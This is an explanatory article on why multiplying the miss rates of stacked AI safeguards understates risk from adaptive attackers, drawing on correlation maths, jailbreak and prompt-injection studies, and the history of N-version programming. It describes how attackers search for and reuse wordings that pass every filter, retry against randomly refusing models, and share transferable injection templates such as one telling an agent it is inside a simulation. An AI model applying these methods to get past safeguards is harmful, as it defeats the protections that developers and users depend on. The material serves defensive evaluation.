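# Why per-layer failure rates cannot be multiplied against adaptive attackers

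## Layered safeguards and the multiplication argument

Defence in depth is the practice of protecting a system with several barriers, so that the failure of one does not by itself lead to harm. Nuclear engineers have long worked this way, and companies that build large language models now do too. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes developers who combine safeguards in training, in deployment and in monitoring after release. A common way to estimate how much protection such barriers give together is to multiply their failure rates. Whether this is correct depends on how the barriers fail and who is trying to get past them.

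A chatbot might have three safeguards. An input filter, often a smaller classifier model, reads each request and blocks it if it looks harmful. The main model, trained to refuse harmful requests, may decline whatever the filter lets through. An output filter then checks the answer before the user sees it. Each component that can stop a harmful request or answer is a *safeguard layer*, and several layers tested and deployed as one system around a model make up a *stack*. The layers usually work under a *veto rule*, which means that any one layer can stop a request or answer. A harmful answer therefore reaches the user only if every layer fails to stop it.

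### Measuring a miss rate

A layer's *miss rate* is the share of harmful inputs from a stated set or distribution that the layer lets through. A 10% miss rate means little unless the reader knows which inputs the testers used and how many.

*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) reports counts for a working stack of this kind. Jev is a filter that scores each prompt for harmfulness. It blocks prompts that score above an upper threshold, and for scores in a middle range it also checks the model's answer. Each prompt is blocked at the input, refused by the model, blocked at the output, or answered, and the four counts add up to the number of prompts in the test set. In a simpler configuration, the filter blocked 517 prompts from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful instructions, and 181 of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, which mixes unsafe prompts with safe ones that resemble them. It also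 blocked 24 of the safe prompts, and the model refused three more.

Counts like these describe the whole stack better than its individual layers. The model could refuse only the prompts that the filter let through, so its refusal count depends on the filter. To find the model's own miss rate, a tester has to run it on the whole set with the filter off. Measuring the *joint miss rate*, the share of harmful inputs that every layer lets through, also requires results from all the layers on the same inputs.

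The tester also has to decide what counts as a miss. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, studied layers that check the actions of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools. Of 1,119 labelled actions, Yang used the 560 labelled "block" to count misses and the 379 labelled "allow" to count false alarms. Some layers sometimes answered "review", which passes the decision to a human, and one layer did so on 47 of the 560 actions. Counting those 47 as missed rather than caught raises that layer's miss rate by more than eight percentage points, and the right choice depends on whether a human reviewer is really there. The inputs matter even more. A layer of 174 fixed text patterns missed 6.1% of the actions it should have blocked in one of Yang's collections and 52.9% in another. This gap arose without any attack, because the second collection came from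 areas, such as cloud services and databases, that the patterns did not target.

### The multiplication argument

Suppose that each of three layers misses 10% of harmful requests. Out of 1,000 such requests, the input filter lets 100 through, the model complies with 10 of these, and the output filter passes one of the 10 answers. Multiplying the rates gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%, so the stack seems a hundred times better than any single layer. Yang reports that people justify stacked checks on agents this way, and gives an example with measured rates in which a rule layer that misses 13.4% and an AI judge that misses 10.5% should together miss about 1.4%.

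The calculation applies the model's 10% compliance rate to the 100 requests that the input filter missed, which is doubtful because that rate was measured on all 1,000. Those 100 are the requests that looked harmless to the filter, and they may well look harmless to the model for the same reason.

The image behind the argument comes from the study of accidents. In *Human error* (2000), the psychologist James Reason compared the defences of a hospital or an aircraft to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes that keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice does not normally cause harm, but harm occurs when the holes in many slices momentarily line up. The image is now also used in AI safety. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, an account of the International AI Safety Report, uses a Swiss cheese diagram to illustrate defence in depth.

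Reason's picture has no failure rates in it. To multiply them, someone has to give each slice a rate and assume that the holes are independent. In *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, a survey of health care professionals who knew the model, Perneger (2005) describes holes that open and close at random and writes that the model draws attention to "randomness, as opposed to deliberate action". That suits a hospital ward, where tired staff and faulty alarms coincide but nobody is looking for the gaps. Perneger also traced the model's versions and found that the well-known one from 2000 appears to be a simplification of a 1997 version. The simplified diagram leaves out the earlier one's causal pathways, so it no longer shows that two holes might have the same cause.

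Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) explain what they call the arithmetic of independence in the textbook *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. If the layers fail independently, the probability that an attack succeeds is the product of their miss rates. In their example, a direct injection, the user types an instruction meant to override the system's rules. The model refuses it 60% of the time, the input filter catches it 70% of the time and the output filter 50%, so the attack succeeds 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 6.0% of the time, against 40% with the model alone. They label these detection rates "illustrative, not empirical". A simulation with 2,000 requests per type of attack came within 1.5 percentage points of the formula, but the simulated layers use the same declared probabilities, so the agreement only checks the algebra.

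Darapaneni and colleagues would be the wrong people to accuse of trusting the product blindly. They point out that layers compound only where each of them can see the attack. When the harmful instruction sits in a document that the system retrieves, the input filter never reads it, and adding that filter to the model lowers the success rate only from 80% to 76%. They then list three ways in which independence itself breaks down:

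- Layers from the same model family tend to fall for the same input.
- Layers that cannot parse a language, such as Telugu typed in Latin letters, fail on it together.
- An attack that gets through the channel between two separated models can collapse the whole arrangement into a single layer.

They keep the arithmetic as a starting point all the same, because it reveals which attacks only one layer can stop.

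Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, use an example with much larger contrasts. They examine alignment techniques, which are methods of making an AI system's own behaviour safe, and cite statements by Google DeepMind and OpenAI that endorse defence in depth. One technique that fails with probability 0.01 leaves a 1% risk. Ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1 leave a risk of one in ten billion, provided that the failures are independent and that harm requires all ten to fail at once. If the failures are perfectly correlated, the risk is still 0.1, ten times that of the single better technique. Dung and Mai then compare seven techniques against seven conditions under which a technique might fail, and tentatively conclude that many of the techniques share such conditions. They call the comparison exploratory, and it contains no measured failure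 rates, so it gives a reason to doubt the one in ten billion figure but no alternative estimate.

### Joint misses with and without independence

Two layers are *independent* if a miss by one makes a miss by the other neither more nor less likely. Their joint miss rate is then the product p1·p2 of their individual miss rates. Equivalently, the second layer's miss rate is the same on the inputs the first layer missed as on all inputs. The multiplication argument depends only on this equality, which a tester can check by counting misses.

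If the layers are not independent, the product needs a correction. Let b1 be 1 for an input that the first layer misses and 0 for one that it catches, and define b2 in the same way for the second layer. The average of b1 over all inputs is p1, and its standard deviation is √(p1(1−p1)). The covariance of b1 and b2 is the joint miss rate minus p1·p2. Dividing that covariance by the two standard deviations gives *phi*, the correlation between the two layers' misses: 0 means no association, and 1 means that the layers always miss together. Solving for the joint miss rate gives the formula that Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, apply to stacks of AI safeguards:

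joint miss rate = p1·p2 + phi·√(p1(1−p1)·p2(1−p2))

The formula is exact for two layers that judge the same inputs. The multiplication argument assumes that phi is zero. For two layers that each miss 10%, the square root is 0.09, so even a small phi makes a large difference.

| phi | Joint miss rate | Share of the first layer's misses that the second also misses |
|---|---|---|
| −0.11 | 0% | 0% |
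| 0 | 1.0% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 19% |
| 0.43 | 4.9% | 49% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

Yang measured a median correlation of 0.43 for pairs of AI judges under the stricter definition of a miss. At that correlation, both layers miss 0.01 + 0.43 × 0.09 = 0.0487 of the inputs, nearly five times what multiplying their failure rates predicts. Alotaibi and Ahmed rightly add that a positive correlation does not make the second layer useless. It still cuts the misses from 10% to 4.9%, though multiplication predicts a cut to 1%.

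Phi can reach 1 only if the two layers have equal miss rates. For p1 no greater than p2, its maximum is √(p1(1−p2) / (p2(1−p1))). If one layer misses 5% and another misses 20%, phi cannot exceed about 0.46. At that value, the weaker layer misses every input that the stronger one misses, and so adds nothing. A phi of 0.43 can therefore mean a useful second layer in one stack and a nearly worthless one in another, so Yang reports both phi itself and phi as a fraction of its maximum.

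Developers often know each layer's miss rate but not how the misses overlap. The individual rates still limit the joint miss rate. It can't exceed the smallest of them, because the stack catches whatever its best layer catches. For n layers, it also can't be lower than the sum of the miss rates minus (n−1), or zero if that number is negative, a lower limit that *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (2020) credits to the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. For example, if two layers miss 70% and 60% of attacks, both must miss at least 30%. For three layers that each miss 10%, the joint miss rate can be anywhere from zero to 10%, and the 0.1% from the multiplication argument is one possibility in that range.

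*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) proves that both limits of that range are attainable, so no calculation from the per-layer miss rates alone can narrow it. The upper limit occurs when all layers share the same ranking of inputs by difficulty and each misses the hardest ones, up to its own miss rate. Every input that the best layer misses is then missed by all the others too. The lower limit occurs when the layers' misses are spread over different inputs as far as possible. Narrowing the range requires running the layers on the same inputs and counting how many inputs they all miss.

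Checking pairs of layers is not enough either. Three layers are independent only if the product rule holds for all three together as well as for each pair. Suppose that, out of 1,000 harmful inputs, each layer misses 100 and any two layers miss exactly 10 in common. Phi is then zero for every pair. If those 10 inputs are the same for every pair, all three layers miss them and the joint miss rate is 1%, ten times the product of the three rates (0.1%). If each pair instead shares a separate group of 10, no input gets past all three layers.

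### One fixed distribution of inputs

The miss rates, phi, the joint miss rate and the limits just given all describe one fixed distribution of inputs, and they can all change when that distribution changes. The upper limit is easy to misread because it applies only to the set on which the miss rates were measured. If the best of three layers misses 10% of a test set, the stack misses at most 10% of that set, however the layers depend on one another, but it might miss everything in a differently chosen set. Yang gives the same warning about the study's own figures, which describe three collections of actions. They don't guarantee anything about the worst case, because someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them.

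Running the layers in sequence can also make the calculation inexact. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that the two-layer formula assumes both layers judge the same input in parallel, whereas a deployed stack runs them one after another. If an early layer rewrites the prompt or adds a prefix, the next layer judges a different text, and a phi measured on the original prompts no longer applies exactly.

Where the inputs come from therefore matters as much as how the layers overlap. *Random traffic* consists of inputs that arrive without regard to how the safeguards work, such as a harmful request typed in the first words that come to mind. The stack's miss rate on a good sample of this traffic predicts how much of it the stack will let through, and so does the product of the layers' miss rates if the layers are independent on that traffic. An *adaptive attacker* changes inputs in response to the safeguards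 and keeps what works, for example by rewording a blocked request and building on whichever version gets furthest. This way, the attacker may find an input that every layer misses, even when the layers are independent on random traffic.

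## Three independent filters that an attacker still gets past

An attacker wants a harmful answer from a chatbot and can word the request in 10,000 ways, numbered 0000 to 9999. The request must pass three filters. Each follows a fixed rule, so it always gives the same verdict on the same wording. Filter A misses every wording whose first digit is 7, filter B every wording whose second digit is 7, and filter C every wording whose third digit is 7. Each filter therefore lets through 1,000 wordings, a miss rate of 10%.

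A layer's *miss set* is the set of inputs it lets through. Any two miss sets have 100 wordings in common, and all three have ten in common, 7770 to 7779. If every wording is equally likely, the digits are independent, so the product rule holds for each pair of filters and for all three together. The joint miss rate is 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%, which is the product of the three individual miss rates. Real filters don't judge requests by their digits, but using digits here makes the independence exact and easy to check.

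### Searching for a wording that passes

A single random try succeeds 0.1% of the time. If the attacker keeps drawing wordings at random, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − 0.999^k, which is 9.5% after 100 tries, 50% after 693 and 95% after 3,000. The first success takes 1,000 tries on average. An attacker who never repeats a failed wording reaches 50% after about 670 tries and must succeed by the 9,991st, and one who can tell which filter blocked a try needs far fewer.

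Once an attacker finds wording that passes all three filters, it passes every time, because the filters are fixed. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, calculated the effect of this kind of repetition on an image classifier. The attacker submits ordinary images until the classifier gets one wrong, then keeps submitting that image. If the error rate is r, the first mistake takes 1/r tries on average. For a classifier that gets 2% of images wrong, that is 50 tries, and an attacker with 10,000 tries can raise the error rate to 99.51%.

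With the three filters in place, 10,000 requests of random traffic produce ten harmful answers on average. An attacker who sends 10,000 requests through the same filters, with the same miss rates, uses about 1,000 of them to find a wording that gets through and gets about 9,000 harmful answers by reusing it. If the attacker then posts wording 7773 on a forum, anyone who reads it can get a harmful answer on the first try.

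### Average and existence

The product of the miss rates is the share of random inputs that pass all three filters, which is the size of the overlap of their miss sets. An attacker needs only one input in that overlap and a way to find it. *Worst-case robustness* is what a system guarantees for every input in a stated set, rather than its average performance over a distribution. The three filters block 99.9% of the 10,000 wordings on average, but they can't guarantee blocking all of them.

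If the filters are exactly independent and each misses something, at least one input must get past them all, because the product of their miss rates is greater than zero. Adding filters shrinks the share of inputs that pass, but the number of possible texts is enormous. A request with 30 places where the writer can choose among three phrasings has 3^30 wordings, about 206 trillion. Ten independent filters that each miss 10% of these wordings would let through one in ten billion, the figure in Dung and Mai's example, which still leaves about 20,600 wordings that work.

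The product does give the expected length of a blind search. The person in the example needs ten tries on average with one filter, 1,000 with three independent filters, and ten billion with ten, which would stop most people. But attackers rarely have to search blindly. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) cites a result on a synthetic dataset, where an adversary reliably found errors in a model whose error rate was below one in 100 million. Random sampling would have needed over 100 million tries on average. The dataset was chosen for its geometry, so the result doesn't carry over directly to text filters, but it shows that a tiny error rate doesn't guarantee a long search.

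Gilmer and colleagues criticised research on image classifiers that resist small changes to an image. Researchers usually started from randomly chosen images, applied the worst small change they could find to each, and reported the average error. Gilmer and colleagues point out that this is still an average over starting images. An attacker who may choose the image can skip the change and submit images until the classifier gets one wrong. Every defence in their survey was open to this "test set attack", since each reported some errors on unaltered images. Many made more such errors than an undefended model, which left them more exposed to the attack.

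Gilmer and colleagues also tried a crude attack on the best defence then available for handwritten digits, which its designers had built to withstand small changes to pixels. They drew a line across the image at a random angle and position. A human could still read the digit, but the classifier failed after a median of six attempts.

### The same miss rates with different overlaps

The overlap between the filters can change while each still misses 1,000 wordings. Multiplying the three failure rates gives 0.1% for every row in the table below.

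| What the three filters miss | Phi for each pair | Wordings that pass all three | Average tries until one passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate groups of 1,000 | −0.11 | 0 | No try succeeds |
| Each pair shares 500, and no wording is common to all three | 0.44 | 0 | No try succeeds |
| Independent | 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| The same 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 10 |

Independence is not sufficient for safety, because ten wordings get past all three independent filters. It is not necessary either. Filters whose missed wordings don't overlap stop every wording on the list, but they are not independent, because if one misses a wording, the others always catch it.

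In the row with a phi of 0.44, pairs of filters overlap about as much as Yang's typical pairs of AI judges, yet nothing gets past all three, because the third filter catches every wording that fools the other two. A developer who looked only at pairs would rate this stack as worse than the independent one, although it is safer on these 10,000 wordings.

Some requests are difficult for every filter to recognise, so it is hard to build filters that miss entirely separate things. Suppose that 50 of the 10,000 wordings are in a dialect that no available filter can read. The joint miss rate then can't fall below 0.5%, five times the product, however many filters the developer adds. *SAGE* (2026), a proposed framework for safeguards around generative models, includes a term for such shared causes of failure in its upper bound on the joint miss rate. As the number of layers grows, the bound shrinks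 towards that term but not below it.

A count of zero also covers only the list. If the attacker thinks of a 10,001st wording, nobody has tested it.

### Repeated attempts on real models

The formula 1 − 0.999^k assumes that a try has the same chance of success on every harmful request. Suppose that half of the requests in a test set have 20 wordings that pass and the other half have none. A random try still succeeds 0.1% of the time on average. But after 693 tries on each request, the attacker has succeeded on 37.5% of them, not the 50% that the formula predicts, and more tries can never raise the figure above 50%. The *attack success rate*, the share of attempted harmful requests that end in a harmful answer, therefore means little unless the attacker and the number of attempts are stated.

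Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, measured how the success rate grows with repeated tries. They ran three automated attacks on 159 harmful requests, with up to 1,000 tries per request, against GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. These are older or smaller models, and no separate filters guarded them. They assume that each request has its own chance of success per try and that these chances follow a Beta distribution, a family of distributions over values between 0 and 1. The share of requests that still resist after N tries then shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where α describes how many very resistant requests there are. With α = 0.4, a value they use in a simulation, ten times as many tries leave about 40% of the resisting requests unbroken, whereas the simple formula predicts almost none.

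On GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that only scrambles letters and capitals did worse than a specially trained attack when each had one try. It had overtaken the trained attack by 15 tries, and at 1,000 tries it succeeded on 92.6% of requests, compared with 75.2% for the trained attack. A ranking of attacks or defences based on one try may therefore be reversed for an attacker who makes more.

Feng and colleagues also tried to predict the success rate at 1,000 tries from only 100. The obvious method, compounding each request's observed success rate, was off by 12 percentage points on average. It assumes that a request that never succeeded in 100 tries never will. Their own method was off by 1.7 points.

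Human attackers show a similar unevenness. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people hid malicious instructions in the emails, files and web pages that AI agents read. An attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and, in most scenarios, also gave the user no hint of it. In about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign that attackers ran out of ideas. After about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, participants had broken it on 13 of 37 target behaviours and on none of the other 24. The attackers saw the whole conversation before they wrote their text, which real attackers usually can't, so Dziemian and colleagues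 treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

### Filters that decide at random

So far each filter has given the same wording the same verdict. But language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal on one try and an answer on the next. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran the same prompts with five different random seeds, the numbers that determine a run's random choices. Even at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness, 5–12% of prompts flipped between refusal and compliance, depending on the model, and at temperature 1, 12–24% did. Some of the flips at temperature 0 came from errors by the automatic judge, and the models refused most prompts consistently.

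Such layers give each wording a chance of passing instead of a fixed verdict. If three layers each decide afresh and separately, a wording's chance of passing all three is the product of its chances at each layer. This holds even if the layers tend to miss the same wordings. But the chances to multiply are those for the particular wording, which the attacker picks. Suppose that the three filters still each let through 10% of wordings on average, but that one wording passes them with chances of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9. It gets past all three 65% of the time, about 650 times as often as multiplying the average miss rates suggests. An attacker who repeats it succeeds within two tries 88% of the time, and within three 96% of the time.

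The attacker first has to find that wording, and chance makes this harder. As Goodfellow notes, an input that works once may not work again, so the attacker has to estimate a success rate for each promising input and decide when to stop looking for a better one. Even so, Goodfellow concludes that if a single classifier gets even one input wrong more often than right, an attacker who repeats that input can expect an error rate above 50%. Similarly, a wording that each of three layers lets through more than half the time will pass all three more than 12.5% of the time, so on average the attacker needs fewer than eight tries.

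Randomness would completely prevent reuse only if every wording had the same chance of getting through. If each of the three filters let any harmful wording through at random 10% of the time, every harmful answer, even the hundredth, would take 1,000 tries on average, and reusing a wording that had worked once would give no advantage. But a filter that responds to what a text says will catch some wordings more reliably than others.

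Randomness also helps attackers who can retry. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call this the Nag Factor in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, after children who keep asking until their parents give in. If a randomised classifier is right about an input with probability p, it is right N times in a row with probability p^N, which falls with every repeat unless p is 0 or 1. If its random choices are fixed in advance, the classifier is either always right or always wrong about that input, so repeating it doesn't help the attacker.

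One test used randomized smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote on what the copies show. Accuracy fell as the attacker resubmitted the same image if the defence drew fresh noise for every query, but stayed constant if it reused the same noise. Fresh noise gave lower accuracy even with 100 noisy copies per vote, the number in the original defence.

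Whether a developer should prefer fixed or random filters therefore depends on whether the attacker can reword the text. An attacker with a single text that can't be altered has a 99.9% chance of never getting it past the three fixed filters, but a 50% chance of getting it past the random ones within 693 tries. An attacker who can reword needs about 1,000 tries on average for the first success in either case, but can reliably reuse the successful wording only against the fixed filters. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) describes a consistent method, which returns the same refusal on every try for prompts it identifies as ones the model would normally refuse. With this method, the share of normally refused prompts that get at least one non-refusal in ten samples grows far more slowly as the temperature rises than it does with ordinary sampling.

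Lucas and colleagues did find one defence that benefited from variation. It adds noise to an image and then cleans the image with a generative model. Against an attacker who could inspect the defence's internals, it classified 88% of images correctly with fresh noise and 67% with a single fixed noise pattern. Rotating among three fixed patterns closed the gap, so the defence needed varied noise, but the noise didn't have to be random.

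### When the average over attackers is the right measure

A developer might care more about the total number of harmful answers than about any single attacker. Thousands of people send harmful requests, and most try only once or twice. If 1,000 people each try one random wording, the three independent filters let through one request on average. For harms that add up answer by answer, such as abusive messages, that average is what matters, and the product of the miss rates measures it correctly.

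A population average measures the wrong thing if one success is enough to cause serious harm. The chance that at least one of the 1,000 people gets through is 63%, the same as for one person who tries 1,000 times. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that at least one of many queries produces a harmful output the aggregate risk. They found that it can be high even when no single query is likely to succeed, and that a developer can forecast it from a much smaller test. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. This supports the use of population averages, but only for attackers who don't adapt. They drew the test queries and the later queries from the same distribution, and they say that real adversaries may adjust their queries to the model.

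Sharing also changes the average. Suppose 1% of harmful requests reuse a wording that works and the rest are random. The stack then lets through 1.1% of all harmful requests, eleven times the product, and nearly all the harmful answers come from that 1%. The average is still meaningful, but it depends mostly on how many people have a working wording, which the developer can't work out from the miss rates.

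In the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow separately argues that it is too optimistic to assume attackers are never present and too pessimistic to assume they always are. The paper compares an undefended image classifier with a hardened one that makes more errors on ordinary images, and estimates that the hardened one is the better choice only if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time. That threshold applies to one kind of attack, but developers could make the same kind of estimate for a stack of filters.

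The developer can also respond to sharing by blocking wordings known to work. In the example, ten wordings pass at first. Once the developer blocks one, a random search for another takes 1,111 tries on average instead of 1,000, and finding all ten one after another takes about 29,000. Goodfellow describes an automatic version that stores every input and returns no classification for any it has seen before. This stops exact repeats, but Goodfellow presents it only as a toy. Attackers can add small variations, legitimate users sometimes send identical messages, and someone with a private copy of the model can prepare many different inputs that work and use each once.

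Average error rates are most useful when attackers risk something with every failed attempt. Goodfellow compares a face recognition camera at the guarded entrance to a secure building with a detector of fake images. Someone who tries to fool the camera risks arrest each time, so a low error rate discourages people from looking for a gap. If attackers can upload fake images from anonymous accounts until one passes, even a detector that is 99% accurate might do badly, and the image that passes may gain credibility from having been checked. The camera also deters attackers less if they can buy the same system and practise at home. Gilmer and colleagues mention a social media site that might ban a user at the first attempt to upload prohibited material. The equivalent for a chatbot is an account ban after a blocked request, which helps more when it is hard to open another account.

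### Most attackers are unskilled

Probably few people have the patience or skill to find a way through, which is the other defence of multiplying the failure rates. But Dziemian and colleagues found that a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results, and that groups of nearly identical attacks succeeded across different tasks and models. One template, which tells the agent that it is inside a simulation with a control panel, accounted for 63 successful attacks across 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models. Four participants contributed all the attacks in four of the five largest groups. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports a similar pattern in an earlier competition, where most attacks suited one target but a significant subset worked on several models and tasks with minimal changes.

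Finding such an attack therefore takes much more skill than using it. In the example, only one person has to do the 1,000 tries. How much the unskilled majority benefits depends on how reliably copied attacks work, and the evidence on this is mixed. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks, the 44 that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5. Attacks didn't always work again even on the model they had first broken, although at least half of these reruns succeeded on the Claude and GPT models. A copied attack that works half the time takes two tries on average to succeed.

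*APort Vault* (2026), a test of whether AI agents make unauthorized payments, found much less transfer. It replayed 2,809 attacks against 14 models at its Levels 2 to 4, which exclude the level where the prompt itself tells the model to comply. No attack succeeded against more than five models, and each of the ten successful single-message attacks worked on only one. In a setting like this, developers can rely more on skilled attackers being rare, because an attack on another company's model is unlikely to work on theirs. But an attack that works on their own system remains a threat until they change something. According to *APort Vault*, a company that switched models to escape a known attack would probably escape that attack but gain no general protection.

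## Independently written software that failed on the same inputs

Software engineers encountered the multiplication argument in the 1970s through *N-version programming*. Because a program may contain undiscovered mistakes, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions on each input and compares the results. If each of two versions fails once in 1,000 demands and the failures are independent, both fail on the same demand once in a million. A version's failure rate corresponds to a layer's miss rate in a stack.

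The number of versions that must fail before the system fails depends on how the computer compares their outputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions Swedish State Railways, which ran two programs to control traffic around Gothenburg and turned the signals red whenever the results differed. This is close to a veto rule, because a wrong signal gets through only if both programs are wrong. With three versions, the computer usually takes a majority vote, and two failures are enough to defeat it.

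Much of the appeal was economic. Supporters argued that each version could be less reliable than a single program would have to be, and that the savings on testing would pay for the extra versions. One suggestion was to buy the versions by mail order from hobbyist programmers. These arguments all depended on the versions rarely failing together.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

Knight and Leveson doubted this because people who work separately on a difficult problem tend to make the same mistakes. To test it, they had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program from the same specification. The program was for an imaginary anti-missile system. It decided whether to launch an interceptor by checking simulated radar echoes against 15 mostly geometric conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside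 a circle of a given radius.

The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. They received 15 sample inputs with the correct outputs, and each finished program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. Knight and Leveson used a different set of tests for each program because a shared set might have removed the same faults from all of them.

They then ran the 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. A program counted as failing on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 output values differed from the reference. Six programs never failed, the average failure rate was 0.07%, and the worst program failed on 0.97% of inputs.

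On 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed, and on two of those inputs, eight failed. To work out how many joint failures to expect if the programs failed independently, Knight and Leveson started from each program's failure rate p_i. The chance that no program fails on an input is P0, the product of all (1 − p_i). The chance that exactly one fails is P1, the sum over all programs of P0·p_i/(1 − p_i). The chance that two or more fail is Pmore = 1 − P0 − P1, so the expected count over n inputs is n·Pmore. Knight and Leveson don't state this count, but it comes to about 126 with their failure rates, so joint failures were roughly ten times as common as expected under independence.

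Their test statistic measures the gap between the observed count K and the expected one in standard deviations:

z = (K − n·Pmore) / √(n·Pmore·(1 − Pmore))

A value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. The result was 100.51.

One Irvine program failed on 936 inputs, and one Virginia program failed on 325 of those, or 35%. The Virginia program's overall failure rate was 0.23%. Multiplying the two programs' overall failure rates predicts about two joint failures. The two programmers studied at different universities, so a shared classroom can't explain the overlap.

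Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the code, and about half involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically equivalent but can give a different answer once the computer rounds the numbers. This mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but it made more than one of them fail on the same input only eight times. Another mistake was to forget that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as zero. One program failed 231 times because of it and another 37 times, and the first failed on all 37 of those inputs. Knowing which mistakes two programs contain is therefore not enough to tell how often they will fail on the same inputs.

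### The criticism and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the founders of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment. Knight and Leveson quote and answer them at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, a heated document written from their own side of the dispute.

The critics claimed different results from a UCLA study with six versions, in which only one pair was identical among the 82 faults that the programmers removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson reply that this counts faults, not failures, and that nobody had tested the UCLA versions for independence. Many of the faults that caused joint failures in their own experiment looked unrelated and were sometimes in quite different parts of the programs. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) examined these faults in detail in *Analysis of faults in an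 N-version software experiment*.

The critics also faulted the experiment's method. They called the programming casual and the testing inadequate, and noted that the UCLA specification was 64 pages long, while the one for the launch program was six. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs were at least as reliable as any for which the UCLA group had published failure rates. They added that the longer specification prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which left the programmers less room to differ. Both sides used students and small programs, so neither could say much about professional teams working on large systems.

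Mark Joseph, one of the former students, raised a better objection. He argued that when most versions fail, the system gives a wrong result only if their errors are similar, because otherwise the computer can detect the disagreement. Knight and Leveson answer that a system which gives no result has failed too. That is true of a flight control program, which has to keep working, but much less so of railway signals, which can turn red, or a chatbot, which can refuse a request when its safeguards disagree.

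The strongest answer to the critics is a NASA-led repetition of the experiment, published as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Teams at four universities wrote 20 versions of the program, and the researchers ran them on 921,000 inputs. The researchers, who included John Kelly, one of the critics, also found that the failures were not independent.

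Extra versions did improve reliability in the original experiment, and Knight and Leveson never claimed otherwise. In their reply they report that a majority vote among three of the 27 programs failed on about 40 inputs per million on average, compared with about 700 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one input per million, so a safety case built on multiplication would have underestimated the failure rate about fortyfold.

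According to Knight and Leveson, critical systems in passenger aircraft must in practice fail no more than once in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, of operation. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming that separately written versions fail independently at such levels, and that the arguments for independence are too weak for engineers to treat it as an axiom.

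### Some inputs are harder than others

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programs can fail on the same inputs even if their programmers never communicate. The derivation below follows Littlewood (1996), *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*.

Consider all the programs that teams might write from a given specification. Let θ(x) be the share of them that fail on input x, so a high θ(x) means that the input is difficult. For a randomly chosen program and a randomly chosen input, the chance of failure is the average of θ over all inputs, E[θ]. Now choose two programs separately. On a particular input x, each fails with chance θ(x), and because the choices were separate, both fail with chance θ(x)². The joint failure rate is the average of this square over all inputs:

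joint failure rate = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

Multiplying the two failure rates gives E[θ]². The joint failure rate is higher than this product by Var(θ), which measures how much the inputs differ in difficulty. The joint rate therefore equals the product only if every input is equally difficult.

Suppose that 10% of inputs are difficult, with a θ of 0.5, and that no program fails on the rest. A single program then fails on 5% of all inputs. Two programs both fail on a quarter of the difficult inputs, which is 2.5% of all inputs. Multiplying their individual failure rates gives 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, a tenth of the true joint rate. The difference of 2.25 percentage points is the variance of θ. If one program fails, the input must be difficult, so the chance that the other fails rises from 5% to 50%.

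Adding more versions widens the gap. Three programs fail together on 1.25% of inputs, a hundred times the product of their individual failure rates, because each extra program halves the joint failure rate instead of dividing it by 20. In the worst case, θ is 1 on some inputs and 0 on all others, so every program fails on exactly the same inputs and extra versions don't reduce joint failures.

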